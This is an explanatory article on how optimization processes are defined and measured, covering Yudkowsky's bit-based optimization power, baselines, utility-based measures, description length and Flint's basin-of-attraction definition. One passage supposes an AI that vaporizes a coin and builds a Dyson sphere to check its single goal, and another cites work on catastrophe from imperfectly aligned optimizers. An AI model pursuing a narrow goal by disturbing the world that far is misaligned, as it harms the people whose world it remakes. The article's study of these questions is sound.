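# Optimization processes: how planners, thermostats and flowing water differ

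## What it means to steer toward a target

An optimization process steers outcomes toward a target, so its end is easier to predict than its route. Examples include a chess champion heading for a win, natural selection, an engineer designing a car and, on some accounts, a ball rolling into a valley. Most writing on the general concept comes from agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety research that studies what agents are and how they work. Control theory, the engineering study of devices that regulate machines and buildings, covers one large class of cases. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page from a research group in agent foundations, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of possible states.

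### A hillside, a room and a road map

Rainwater runs down a hillside into a pond. A thermostat set to 20 °C keeps a room close to that temperature by switching a heater on and off. A route finder compares the roads on its map and proposes the quickest way to the address a driver enters. These systems have little in common physically, but the same few terms describe them all.

The *state* of a system is a complete description of it at one moment. For the hillside, that means the position and speed of every drop, and for the room, the temperature everywhere in it and whether the heater is running. The set of all possible states is the *state space*. An *outcome* is the state in which a process ends, or the part of that state that matters to the person asking, such as the time the driver arrives. The *target* is the small set of states, or the top of a ranking of states, that a process tends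 toward, such as water in the pond, a room near 20 °C, or an early arrival.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better. *Aiming at the Target*, a 2008 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example A < B ~ C < D ~ E, where A is the worst outcome, B and C are equally good, and D and E tie for best. For the driver, A might be an hour-long trip, B and C two different forty-minute trips, and D and E two thirty-minute trips. The ordering records only rank, not how much better D is than B, so it isn't enough to determine whether a certain B is better than a gamble between A and D. That comparison also requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and the probabilities of the outcomes.

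The system doesn't have to store this ranking. A route finder stores travel times and compares them, but even with no list of heights stored in the hillside, an observer can rank positions from high to low and watch the water move along the ranking. Yudkowsky allows for both cases in *Optimization* when he refers to a process's "implicit or explicit preference ordering".

A *disturbance* is an outside change to the system while it runs, such as a log falling across the stream, someone opening a window, or the police closing a road. The thermostat responds to the open window through *feedback*, which means that the results of its past actions reach it as a measurement and affect what it does next. It is a *feedback controller*, a device that measures a quantity, compares it with a reference value (the *set point*, here 20 °C) and acts to reduce the difference.

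The route finder has a *world model*, an internal representation that it uses to predict what would follow from an action. Its model is a map with a travel time for each stretch of road. It also carries out a *search*: it generates possible courses of action and rates them to find a good one. A *planner* is a system that predicts the results of several possible courses of action, rates them and carries out the best one found. Since the route finder only gives advice, it is strictly speaking a planner only when combined with a driver who follows that advice. The water has no world model and does no search, and nothing measures how far it still has to fall.

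### Predicting the destination without the route

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky, who describes himself as a very weak chess player, asks what he believes when he believes that the former world champion Garry Kasparov is stronger than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". He believes that if the two play each other, the final position will probably be one of the many that count as wins for Kasparov. The stronger he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on that class of positions. His belief can't be about particular moves, because in any position he would guess the same move for both players, the best one he can find himself.

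In a companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky develops the point with an imaginary chess opponent. Suppose he writes down, for every position, the probability he assigns to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and a computer then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. He calls this player RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". In any position, his forecast of RYK's next move is identical to his forecast of Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat RYK and lose badly to Kasparov.

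RYK and Kasparov differ in what an unlikely move suggests. When RYK makes a move to which Yudkowsky gave a tiny probability, it has most likely blundered, and his hopes of winning rise. His hopes fall when Kasparov makes such a move, because Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed. Yudkowsky notes that this can happen only because he cannot work out everything that follows from what he knows, and so has probabilities for the next move but not for whole games.

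One commenter under the essay pointed out that a similar pattern appears when an opponent moves completely at random, since nobody can guess the moves but everybody can guess that the opponent will lose. The loss is predictable because the other player is skilled enough to steer the game to a win. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's point, but it shows that people can't tell from a predictable result alone which participant produced it.

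Yudkowsky's second example has no opponent. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district. An astronomer, by contrast, predicts where a planet will be by calculating forward from present positions. Some simple systems don't require calculating every step. If a coin on a table turns over once a minute, anyone can tell which side will be up after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn, but the same method also gives the coin's position at every minute before then. For the drive, Yudkowsky can predict the destination but not the route, and he needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there.

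*Optimization* turns the observation into a rule of thumb. The label "optimizing" is worth using when knowing a process's goals makes prediction easier than tracking its internal state and each of its actions. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, meets this test because a weak player can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make. A billiard table normally doesn't, because predicting where the balls will stop requires following every collision.

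One of two objections that readers raised under *Belief in Intelligence* concerned pinball. Nobody can calculate the ball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another commenter replied that the probability of each bounce is enough to predict where the ball ends up, without considering where it is "trying" to go, but our probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict that he wins, since RYK chooses its moves with the same probabilities and loses.

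This reply holds up, but it depends on the observer's limits. A being that could calculate chess to the end would not need to refer to Kasparov's aims. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he calls his criterion epistemic, meaning that it concerns what an observer knows. A powerful enough mind could treat a human brain as a machine. Referring to aims also adds nothing when a simpler description is available, such as saying that a coin always lands heads.

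The other objection came from control theory. The commenter wrote that with a thermostat set to 20 °C, one can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heater will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He found nothing mysterious in this, since all control systems behave that way. His example does not refute Yudkowsky, who had said that "intelligence" was too narrow a word for such cases and had included natural selection among them. But it does show that predictable outcomes from unpredictable actions reveal little about the mechanism, since a champion's win and a steady room temperature both fit that pattern.

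### Solving a problem and changing the world

In mathematics, to optimize is to find the input that makes some function as small or as large as possible. The function is called the *objective function*, and the allowed inputs make up the *feasible region*. For example, if f(x) = (x − 3)² + 1 and x can be any real number, f has its smallest value, 1, at x = 3, because a square is never negative. A route finder solves the same kind of problem. Its feasible region is the set of connected routes from start to finish, its objective function adds up the travel times along a route, and the solution is the route with the smallest total.

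When a route planner finishes, it has produced a list of roads, but the car is still in the drive. The 2019 essay *Two senses of "optimizer"* distinguishes two meanings of the word. An optimizer can be something that runs an optimization algorithm, such as a computer running a linear program solver (software that finds the best value of a linear function under linear constraints). It can also be something that optimizes its environment, as humans do when they reliably act to push their surroundings in a certain direction.

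A thermostat can change a room's temperature without solving a minimization problem. A route finder with no driver solves one but changes nothing on the road, and a self-driving car that computes its own route does both. A physicist can describe a stream as moving toward lower potential energy and write down a function that decreases along the way. This can make the stream seem to be solving a minimization problem, but the physicist does the calculation.

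In the discussion below the essay, a commenter objected that the distinction is not sharp. A program that solves equations is also a physical machine that acts on the world, and it could come to steer its surroundings through side effects or as its task gradually widens. The reply was that the distinction does not depend on the program being separate from the world. That seems right. The route finder's processor warms the air around it, but its search does not select for warm air. Whether a given solver might later start to steer the world is a fair question, but it only makes sense if the two senses are distinct.

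### Outcome, recovery and mechanism

People who disagree about whether something optimizes, in the physical sense, are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the outcome ranks unusually high among all the ways things could have gone. *Measuring Optimization Power* scores a process by how small a share of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good. They may be asking whether the system returns to its target when something pushes it away, which is Alex Flint's test in *The ground of optimization* (2020). They may also be asking what happens inside the system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) study the case in which a trained model, such as a neural network, is itself an optimizer.

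A system can easily fit one of these answers without fitting another. If thirty coins lie on a table, all heads up, the arrangement is special to anyone who prefers heads, because tossing the whole set would produce it only about once in a billion tries. But if someone turns one coin over, it stays turned over. Similarly, Flint observes that a satellite in a carefully chosen orbit has no tendency to return to it after a small change to its path. A ball at the bottom of a valley does roll back when someone pushes it up the slope, though it contains nothing that measures or compares.

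We also can't tell how a system works from the fact that it returns to its target after a disturbance. Suppose two rooms both stay at 20 °C. In one, a thermostat runs the heater. In the other, a computer reads the weather forecast, simulates a hundred heating schedules and picks the best. A visitor could not tell from the thermometers alone which room had the thermostat.

Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can even drive to the supermarket without planning. In the comments under *Aiming at the Target*, Richard Kennaway replied that water gets to the foot of a hill without planning, and that he had built a simulated robot that walked over rough ground and hunted food particles. He knew the robot did no planning because he had made it. He considered it anthropomorphism to infer a plan from a success unless someone could show planning in the mechanism.

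He also proposed a test in which someone follows a list of turns without being told the destination, to see where they end up. Nick Tarleton replied that such a driver has no destination to aim for, and that someone who knew it would find a way round a closed street. Kennaway answered that knowing the destination does not help a driver who ignores it once the plan is made. Both are right about the drivers they describe, but neither driver corrects course along the way, so their failures don't count against planning itself.

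Abram Demski, another researcher in agent foundations, thinks the notion of an optimization process should be split in two. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he distinguishes *selection*, which means choosing among options that the process can try and rate, from *control*, which means steering along the one path actually taken. He says he has no precise formal statement of the difference.

There is no accepted formal definition of optimization in general either. *Defining optimization*, another page in Dovetail's wiki, reports that people tend to feel they know it when they see it. A cap on a water bottle sharply limits where the water can go, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. Yudkowsky denies that stars are optimization processes, while Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. Dovetail agrees with Flint about the ball but finds agents the more interesting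 class.

A definition of steering must also rule out the trivial case where someone declares, after the fact, that whatever a system did was its target. When a reader raised a version of this worry in the comments on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky answered that a supposed preference must predict something beforehand, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. Writers also differ on what "optimization power" means. Yudkowsky uses it for a total, the improbability of what a process achieved, while Dovetail uses it for a rate, optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

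## Measuring optimization by the smallness of the target

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small a target a process has hit. The calculation requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a way to measure the size of any set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, a set's size can be the number of outcomes in it.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

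Take the room with its thermostat set to 20 °C, and suppose that the temperature could end up anywhere from 0 to 40 °C. Cut that range into 80 cells, each half a degree wide, treat them all as equally likely, and rank them by how close they lie to 20 °C. If the room settles at 20.7 °C, it has missed the two best cells, which touch 20 °C on either side, and it ties for next best with the cell from 19 to 19.5 °C. So four cells are at least as good as the outcome, including the one the room is in. Four divided by 80 is one twentieth, and the last step is to take minus the logarithm to base 2:

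−log₂(4/80) = log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 bits

This number is the *optimization power*. One bit means the outcome is in the best half of the possibilities, two bits mean the best quarter, and each further bit halves the share. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the shares get extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let us add the bits of independent results. If two separate rooms each hit a one-in-twenty target, the chance of both doing so is 1/400, which is 8.6 bits, or twice 4.3.

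When the cells aren't equally likely, we add up their probabilities instead of counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay from May 2023, uses this more general version:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the *baseline*, the probability distribution over outcomes that we assume would hold without any optimization. The essay calls it the default distribution and lets it mean either what we believe would happen if we did nothing or what would follow from some default action.

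Yudkowsky also describes the score as a kind of negative entropy, relative to a preference ordering. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting removes one bit of uncertainty, so by the second law of thermodynamics one bit of entropy must go somewhere else, perhaps into space as a photon of waste heat. People don't care about that photon, and Yudkowsky argues that they could never optimize anything if they cared about every photon as much as they do about the switch.

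### The baseline decides the score

Now suppose that the same house, with its heating off, would stay between 15 and 25 °C because the weather is mild and the walls are thick. Only 20 cells are possible, so the same final temperature scores log₂(20/4), or about 2.3 bits. The score is two bits lower, though the thermostat has done nothing differently, because the walls and the weather had already narrowed 80 cells to 20.

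The score for a ball rolling down a slope can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose the ground is divided into 1,024 cells of different heights, lower cells rank above higher ones, and the ball comes to rest in the lowest. If the baseline ignores gravity and treats every cell as equally likely, the ball has hit a target of one in 1,024 and scores 10 bits. If the baseline includes gravity and friction, and every slope leads down to that cell, the ball was certain to end there and scores 0 bits.

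A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay asked whether this measure makes the principle of least action infinitely intelligent. According to this principle of physics, a body takes the path for which a quantity called the action is smallest (strictly speaking, stationary). If the baseline spreads probability smoothly over all conceivable paths, the path the body takes has probability zero, so its score is infinite. The score falls to zero once the baseline includes the laws of motion.

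Yudkowsky says the baseline should describe how probable things are "in the absence of optimization". This doesn't settle the case of the ball, because we would have to decide whether gravity counts as optimization before using the formula, and that is what we wanted to find out.

We can get a sensible baseline for a thermostat by switching it off and watching the house. A baseline is harder to get for a person. When a friend drives a passenger to the airport, the natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction. But the passenger's actual beliefs don't supply that baseline, because he expects to arrive whichever turns his friend takes. To imagine the random driver, he has to set aside his friend's competence while keeping everything else he knows about the city, and he can only do that if he has already identified his friend as the agent. So the measure is better for checking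 a suspected optimizer than for finding one.

It can also be hard to decide which outcomes count as the same. A complete state of the world includes the optimizer, so a room at 20 °C with a thermostat on the wall and the same room at 20 °C with a bare wall are different states. Treating them as the same outcome means ignoring the thermostat, which is easy because it is a small box. If the optimizer has rebuilt half a continent, it is much less clear which world without it should count as the same outcome.

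One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default distribution was the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of what we wanted to learn from the measure, namely which tasks are hard. Another commenter worried that someone who knew everything about a system could never call it an optimizer, since nothing it did would surprise them. The reply was that the score measures how surprised someone would be if they believed no optimizer was present, which anyone can work out even if they know there is one.

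The same reply separated measuring optimization from defining it. On this view, a system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering, and the bits measure only how far it has moved. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page in Dovetail's wiki, makes the same distinction. An ordering of states and an ordering of times are enough to determine whether a system is moving up, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

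### When talk of a target shortens the description

Any outcome gets a high score if we choose the preference ordering to suit it. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets an irregular string of heads and tails, a mind that wanted exactly that string would have scored 30 bits. Yudkowsky excludes such cases by requiring that a statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is save more bits in describing what happens than the statement itself takes. The irregular string fails this test because spelling out the wish takes about 30 bits, as many as spelling out the string. He offers the condition as a test for when to take the "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as having aims.

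Describing the ball as having a target easily meets the condition if the listener already has a height map. Suppose we release the ball 100 times from different places and record the cell where it stops each time. Listing the cells one by one takes 10 bits each, or 1,000 bits in total. For a listener with the map, "it ends in the lowest cell" replaces the whole list with a few words.

On fixed ground, though, there is no need to mention a target, just as there is no need to for the coin that always lands heads. Saying "It always stops in cell 517" is just as useful as describing a target.

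If someone reshapes the ground before each release, the lowest cell moves, so predicting "cell 517" stops working while predicting "the lowest cell" still works. A physicist who knew the shape of the ground and the starting point could calculate the path. An observer who couldn't follow the bounces could still use the target to predict where the path ends, as the airport passenger does.

This observer could also say that friction drains the ball's energy until the ball settles at the bottom. That sentence is about as short as "it seeks the lowest cell" and makes the same prediction, so a criterion based on length doesn't favor either one. The condition therefore excludes the ball on fixed ground but doesn't clearly exclude it in general.

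Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual result is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, but it affects only what we can infer from the score, not the score itself.

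### Small targets that are easy to hit

The measure reflects how rare good outcomes are. Many readers expected it to reflect how hard those outcomes are to achieve, and most of their counterexamples rely on the difference between rarity and difficulty.

Two tasks show most clearly that a smaller target can be easier to hit. Each requires an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output has to be a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less. Yet composing a song is hard, while a few lines of code solve the first task.

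Yudkowsky replied that the bit task looks easy because we immediately think of a short program for it and don't notice the work of inventing it. If we could only try random strings and check them with a black box, the bit task would be harder. He concluded that "impressiveness" is a more complicated notion that we should build out of optimization power. That seems reasonable, but his argument requires a black box that returns only yes or no. If it returned a graded score, such as the number of neighboring bits that differ, a simple program could correct the bits one at a time, and the rarer target would again be much easier to hit.

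Readers raised the same issue about the shape of the search space. A process that climbs a single hill seems less capable than one that finds the highest peak in a mountain range, even if both end on an equally rare spot. Yudkowsky answered that this is a question about effort, and effort depends on who is searching. He pointed to a program, written shortly before, that plays provably perfect checkers. He thought it absurd to conclude from this that checkers takes no optimization, and he called the program the most powerful possible optimizer for that game.

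Enlarging the list of outcomes also raises the score. Suppose a machine has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. The machine scores about 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits, and about 66 bits for the same 0 if there is room for twenty. A baseline that gave little weight to very long numbers would reduce the difference, but then the score would again depend on the choice of baseline.

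The opposite problem arises when a goal has few possible outcomes. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not come up heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors that captures a star's energy) to power an endless search for evidence that it was tricked. Its score can never exceed about one bit, because the coin already had an even chance of not coming up heads. That score is right in terms of the goal, but we can't infer from a low score how much of the world a process will disturb to achieve its goal.

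Yudkowsky didn't intend the score as a measure of intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and which therefore also depends on resources and breadth. Another commenter pointed out that a village idiot with the password to a huge abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein. Whether effort itself has a good general measure is a separate question. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter approach it in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?* by considering the problem and the algorithm that solves it. They observe that no formal framework has yet put problems and solution algorithms into a broader context.

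### Gambles, utilities and an impossibility result

When an action can lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores it by its expected optimization power, which is the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities under that action. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay had proposed much the same measure for a machine that solves a puzzle with eight positions. The machine scores 3 bits each time it reaches the single best position, and the scores from separate runs add up, so two runs give 6 bits. The reader found it odd that running the machine again should make it more powerful, and suggested using the sum for the optimization exerted so far and the expected score per run for the machine's power.

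Even when nobody optimizes, the average score is above zero. With three equally likely outcomes, the worst scores 0 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the best 1.58, so the average by chance is 0.72 bits.

A more serious problem is that the measure uses only the ranking of the outcomes. If the three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

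The 2023 essay tries to repair this by asking what share of the baseline's expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ P(y)·(u(y) − u(worst)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

Utilities have to be measured from the worst outcome because they have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged.

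The essay rejects this version because it depends too much on the worst outcome. Adding an imaginary disaster that has no chance of happening changes the score. The essay says this can make the score arbitrarily low, but under the formula it can raise the score instead. With equally likely utilities of 0, 1 and 10, reaching the best outcome scores 0.14 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million raises the score to 1.58 bits, which is Yudkowsky's original value. The essay is still right that an impossible event shouldn't matter. The formula also fails the case that motivated it. The second best of three outcomes always scores 0, however good it is, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the sum.

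A better measure might satisfy six conditions. Let p be the baseline, q the distribution over outcomes that an action produces, and u the utility function.

- Small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying u by a positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding a constant to u doesn't change it either.
- The score is zero if q has the same expected utility as p.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
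- A random choice between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each.

The only measures that satisfy all six are rescaled versions of expected utility. By the last condition, the score must be an average over outcomes of some function v. Because higher expected utility has to mean a higher score, averages of v must rank all gambles exactly as averages of u do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on when choices fit a utility function, then implies that v = a·u + b for some positive a. The fourth condition fixes b, which leaves

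OP(p, q, u) = a·(E_q[u] − E_p[u])

where E_q and E_p are averages under the action and under the baseline. One can take a to be 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities, for example, and the score is then the gain in expected utility as a fraction of that gap. This is a perfectly usable number, but it tells us nothing that expected utility didn't. The result does not rule out a more illuminating choice of a, which may depend on p and u, and it doesn't apply to measures that violate one of the conditions.

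Yudkowsky's measure violates three of the conditions: continuity, a score of zero when expected utility is unchanged, and a higher score for higher expected utility. One could argue in its defense that a measure of optimization shouldn't have to meet these conditions. If legal work pays better than successful armed robbery, someone who wants income should prefer the job, but getting the job doesn't necessarily take more optimization. A commenter on the 2023 essay also argued that only agents need utilities, to choose between gambles, while optimization in general requires only an ordering of outcomes.

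An order-only measure is hard to apply to a process that lasts for many steps, though. The 2024 essay *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers ranking the states and combining the ranks along a trajectory. Ranks don't show how far apart the states are, so adding or averaging them isn't justified. The only option left is to take a quantile, such as the median, and which quantile to use is another choice that somebody has to make.

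Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested giving up the sixth condition instead. His measure starts from disturbance in a special sense, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline, whether for better or worse. The optimization in an action is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. For improvements,

OP(p, q, u) = the minimum of D(p‖r) over all r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u]

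where D(p‖r) = Σ p(x)·log₂(p(x)/r(x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A second term, with a minus sign, covers actions that make things worse. Movement that doesn't help toward the goal earns no credit.

Under this measure, the AI with the coin scores about 4 bits if it reduces the chance of heads from a half to one in a thousand, and about 9 if it reduces the chance to one in a million, so its obsessive checking now counts. But making heads impossible scores infinity, so a person who turned the coin over and glued it down with perfect glue would also get an infinite score.

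### Making the world easier to encode

Yudkowsky's message-length condition concerns an observer who finds a shorter way to describe the same events. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) presents a different link between optimization and description, in which the code stays fixed and the world changes to fit it.

An efficient code gives short strings to common things. In Morse code, the frequent letter E is a single dot, while Q takes four symbols. The best code for a probability model uses −log₂ P(x) bits for a state x, apart from rounding. If the model assigns a high probability to a certain plot of land having a house on it, the code gives a finished house a short description and a pile of lumber a long one. A builder who turns the lumber into a house therefore shortens the description of the plot.

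Any utility function on a finite set of states gives such a model, if we make the probability of each state proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the codes take 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits. Each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit, so maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected code length are the same task. The expected length also splits into two parts:

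expected code length = H(q) + D(q‖m)

Here q is the distribution of states that the action produces, m is the model built from the utilities, and H(q) is the entropy of q, or how unpredictable the state is. So an expected utility maximizer can be seen as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model. Readers pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference contains nearly the same expression.

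*Towards Measures of Optimisation* identifies a weakness in this way of counting optimization in bits. The bits saved are just the units of utility gained, so multiplying the utilities by ten means that going from the worst state to the best saves 20 bits instead of 2, even though the preferences haven't changed.

In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, a reader objected that compression can be trivial. Suppose a state of the world takes 100 bits to write down and someone likes three quarters of all states. Specifying one of the states they like still takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying them completely saves less than half a bit. The reply was that the saving should be this small, because so large a target is easy to hit.

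The same reader then described a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, each goal is one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, which is 44 bits, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. The reply was that lifting uses energy that could have improved other parts of the world, so the difference appears when we measure the whole world and not only the wall. This works if energy has other uses that someone values. It also means that we can't work out how much lifting a goal requires from the number of bits for the wall alone.

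### Optimization power as a dial

More recent work mostly treats optimization power as a parameter that can be increased, rather than as a score for a finished result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a power k, a value function g and a starting distribution p, and returns a new distribution over states. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit it approaches the maximum available, with nearly all the probability on states where g is close to that maximum.

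The main example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If three states start out equally likely and have g(x) values of 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities at k = 1 are about 9, 24 and 67 percent. At k = 10, the best state has a probability of more than 99.99 percent. At k ≈ 0.69, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the same as in the model built from utilities in the previous example.

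The starting distribution serves as the baseline, and k = 0 counts as no optimization by definition. This avoids the problem of pure chance scoring above zero on average, but k isn't a count of bits. In the three-state example, Yudkowsky's expected score rises from 0.72 bits at k = 0 to 1.20 at k = 1 and can never exceed 1.58, while k has no upper limit. We also can't compare k between different optimizers, because the definition allows an optimizer that jumps straight to a best state at any k above zero. That optimizer achieves more at k = 0.001 than the Boltzmann one does at k = 10.

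Cross and colleagues use the dial to study what happens to human values when a powerful agent optimizes an imperfect copy of them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter, λ, which it interprets as optimization pressure. Lowering λ keeps an agent's behavior closer to a baseline distribution over policies (rules for choosing actions). The paper shows that an agent kept close enough to the baseline can improve on current performance, even where a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same imperfect goal would cause a catastrophe.

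## Defining optimization by recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, defines optimization by where a system goes from many different starting points and where it goes after a disturbance. This definition doesn't require choosing a baseline, as scoring an outcome by its improbability does.

An *optimizing system*, in Flint's sense, tends to move toward a small set of states, the *target set*, from any state in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, so for a house under construction it includes the builders as well as the bricks. Flint defines it this way to avoid assuming that one part does the optimizing and another part undergoes it.

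### Overwriting a square root

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimizing

f(x) = (x² − 2)²

This function is never negative, and it equals zero only at √2 ≈ 1.414 and at −√2. The program uses *gradient descent*, which means that at each step it calculates the slope of the function at its current estimate and moves the estimate a little way downhill. The slope is 4x(x² − 2) and the step size is 0.001, so each step makes the change

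x → x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

At the starting estimate of 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. After roughly 1,300 steps the slope is within 10⁻⁸ of zero, and the program stops.

Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and later steps bring it back down to √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable mid-calculation. This one recovers because each step uses only the current estimate, so overwriting it with 5 has the same effect as starting from 5.

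The program Flint gives does not recover from every overwriting, as a few values show. He claims that it does, and he counts every number the computer can store as a possible starting point.

| New estimate | Next estimate | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.54 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 0 | none, because the slope is zero | the program stops at 0 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −√2 |
| 22 | −20.42 | √2 |
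| 100 | −3,899.2 | the estimates grow until the program fails |

At 100 the slope is almost four million, so the program overshoots and lands much farther from the target. The next step takes it to about 237 million. At 0 the function has a small peak where the slope is zero, so the program stops there.

The basin of attraction of √2 is the set of estimates from which the program ends at √2. It contains every number from just above 0 to about 15.9. Between there and about 22.4, a step jumps across zero and the estimate can end at either root, which is why 20 and 22 lead to different answers. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step lands farther from zero than the last. If either root were acceptable, the basin would be nearly everything between −22.4 and 22.4.

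The basin depends on the whole system, not just the function. With a step size of 0.00001, an estimate of 100 falls to about 60 and then to √2, though the program needs about a hundred times as many steps to finish.

The example also supports a reviewer's argument, published with *The ground of optimization*, that the definition's clause about disturbances is redundant because a disturbance just puts the system in a new state. If that state is in the basin, the system will move toward the target, and if it isn't, the definition doesn't guarantee that it will. The argument is correct for a single disturbance that doesn't change the rules of motion. Still, the clause is a reminder to ask which disturbances keep the system in its basin.

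### From a ball to a building site

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition. The basin contains all the positions on the slopes, and the target is the bottom. If someone moves the ball or gives it a push, it still ends up at the bottom. But if someone builds a wall across the slope, the ball stops at the wall.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The ball can start in the same places and has the same target, but now the robot lifts it over the wall when it gets stopped there. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot.

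According to Flint, billiard balls in motion don't qualify as optimization. If someone moves one of them, they all come to rest in a different arrangement, so they don't tend toward any particular one. A satellite that never returns to its old orbit after a disturbance doesn't qualify either.

Both verdicts depend on the target. Friction stops the billiard balls no matter how we disturb them along the way, so the table is an optimizing system if the target is "all balls at rest". A satellite low enough to touch the upper atmosphere gradually loses height, so it behaves much like the ball in the valley if the target is "wreckage on the ground".

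For the tree, Flint imagines a sealed cube, 100 meters on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. The target set contains all the arrangements in which the tree has reached its full size. There are many of these, because branches can fork in many ways, but they are a tiny share of the ways to arrange the same atoms. Cutting off a branch changes which of these arrangements the tree reaches, but it doesn't stop the growth. Flint adds that a tree can sprout a new trunk even after someone cuts it down at the base. Many broadleaved trees do this, though most conifers don't.

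The builders work in a closed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a few walls at night, the builders put them up again the next day. Their basin is wide, but a disturbance that killed the builders or destroyed the materials would push the system out of it, and the system would no longer tend toward a finished house. Flint says a system "dies" when it leaves its basin.

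### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large those disturbances can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles the critical parts of its computer's memory.

*Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. When a robot moves a vase, the robot and the vase are clearly separate, but the tree has no such division. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors, but it isn't a part of the cube. The tree's DNA is in the cube, but every cell has its own copy, and the DNA does nothing without the cells around it.

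A system's *retargetability* is higher when a smaller change is enough to give it a different target. Changing the 2 in the square root program's slope formula to a 3, a one-bit change, makes the program compute √3 instead. Flint rates the tree's retargetability as intermediate because giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells. That is true of a grown tree, but a single change to its DNA would have been enough when it was one fertilized cell.

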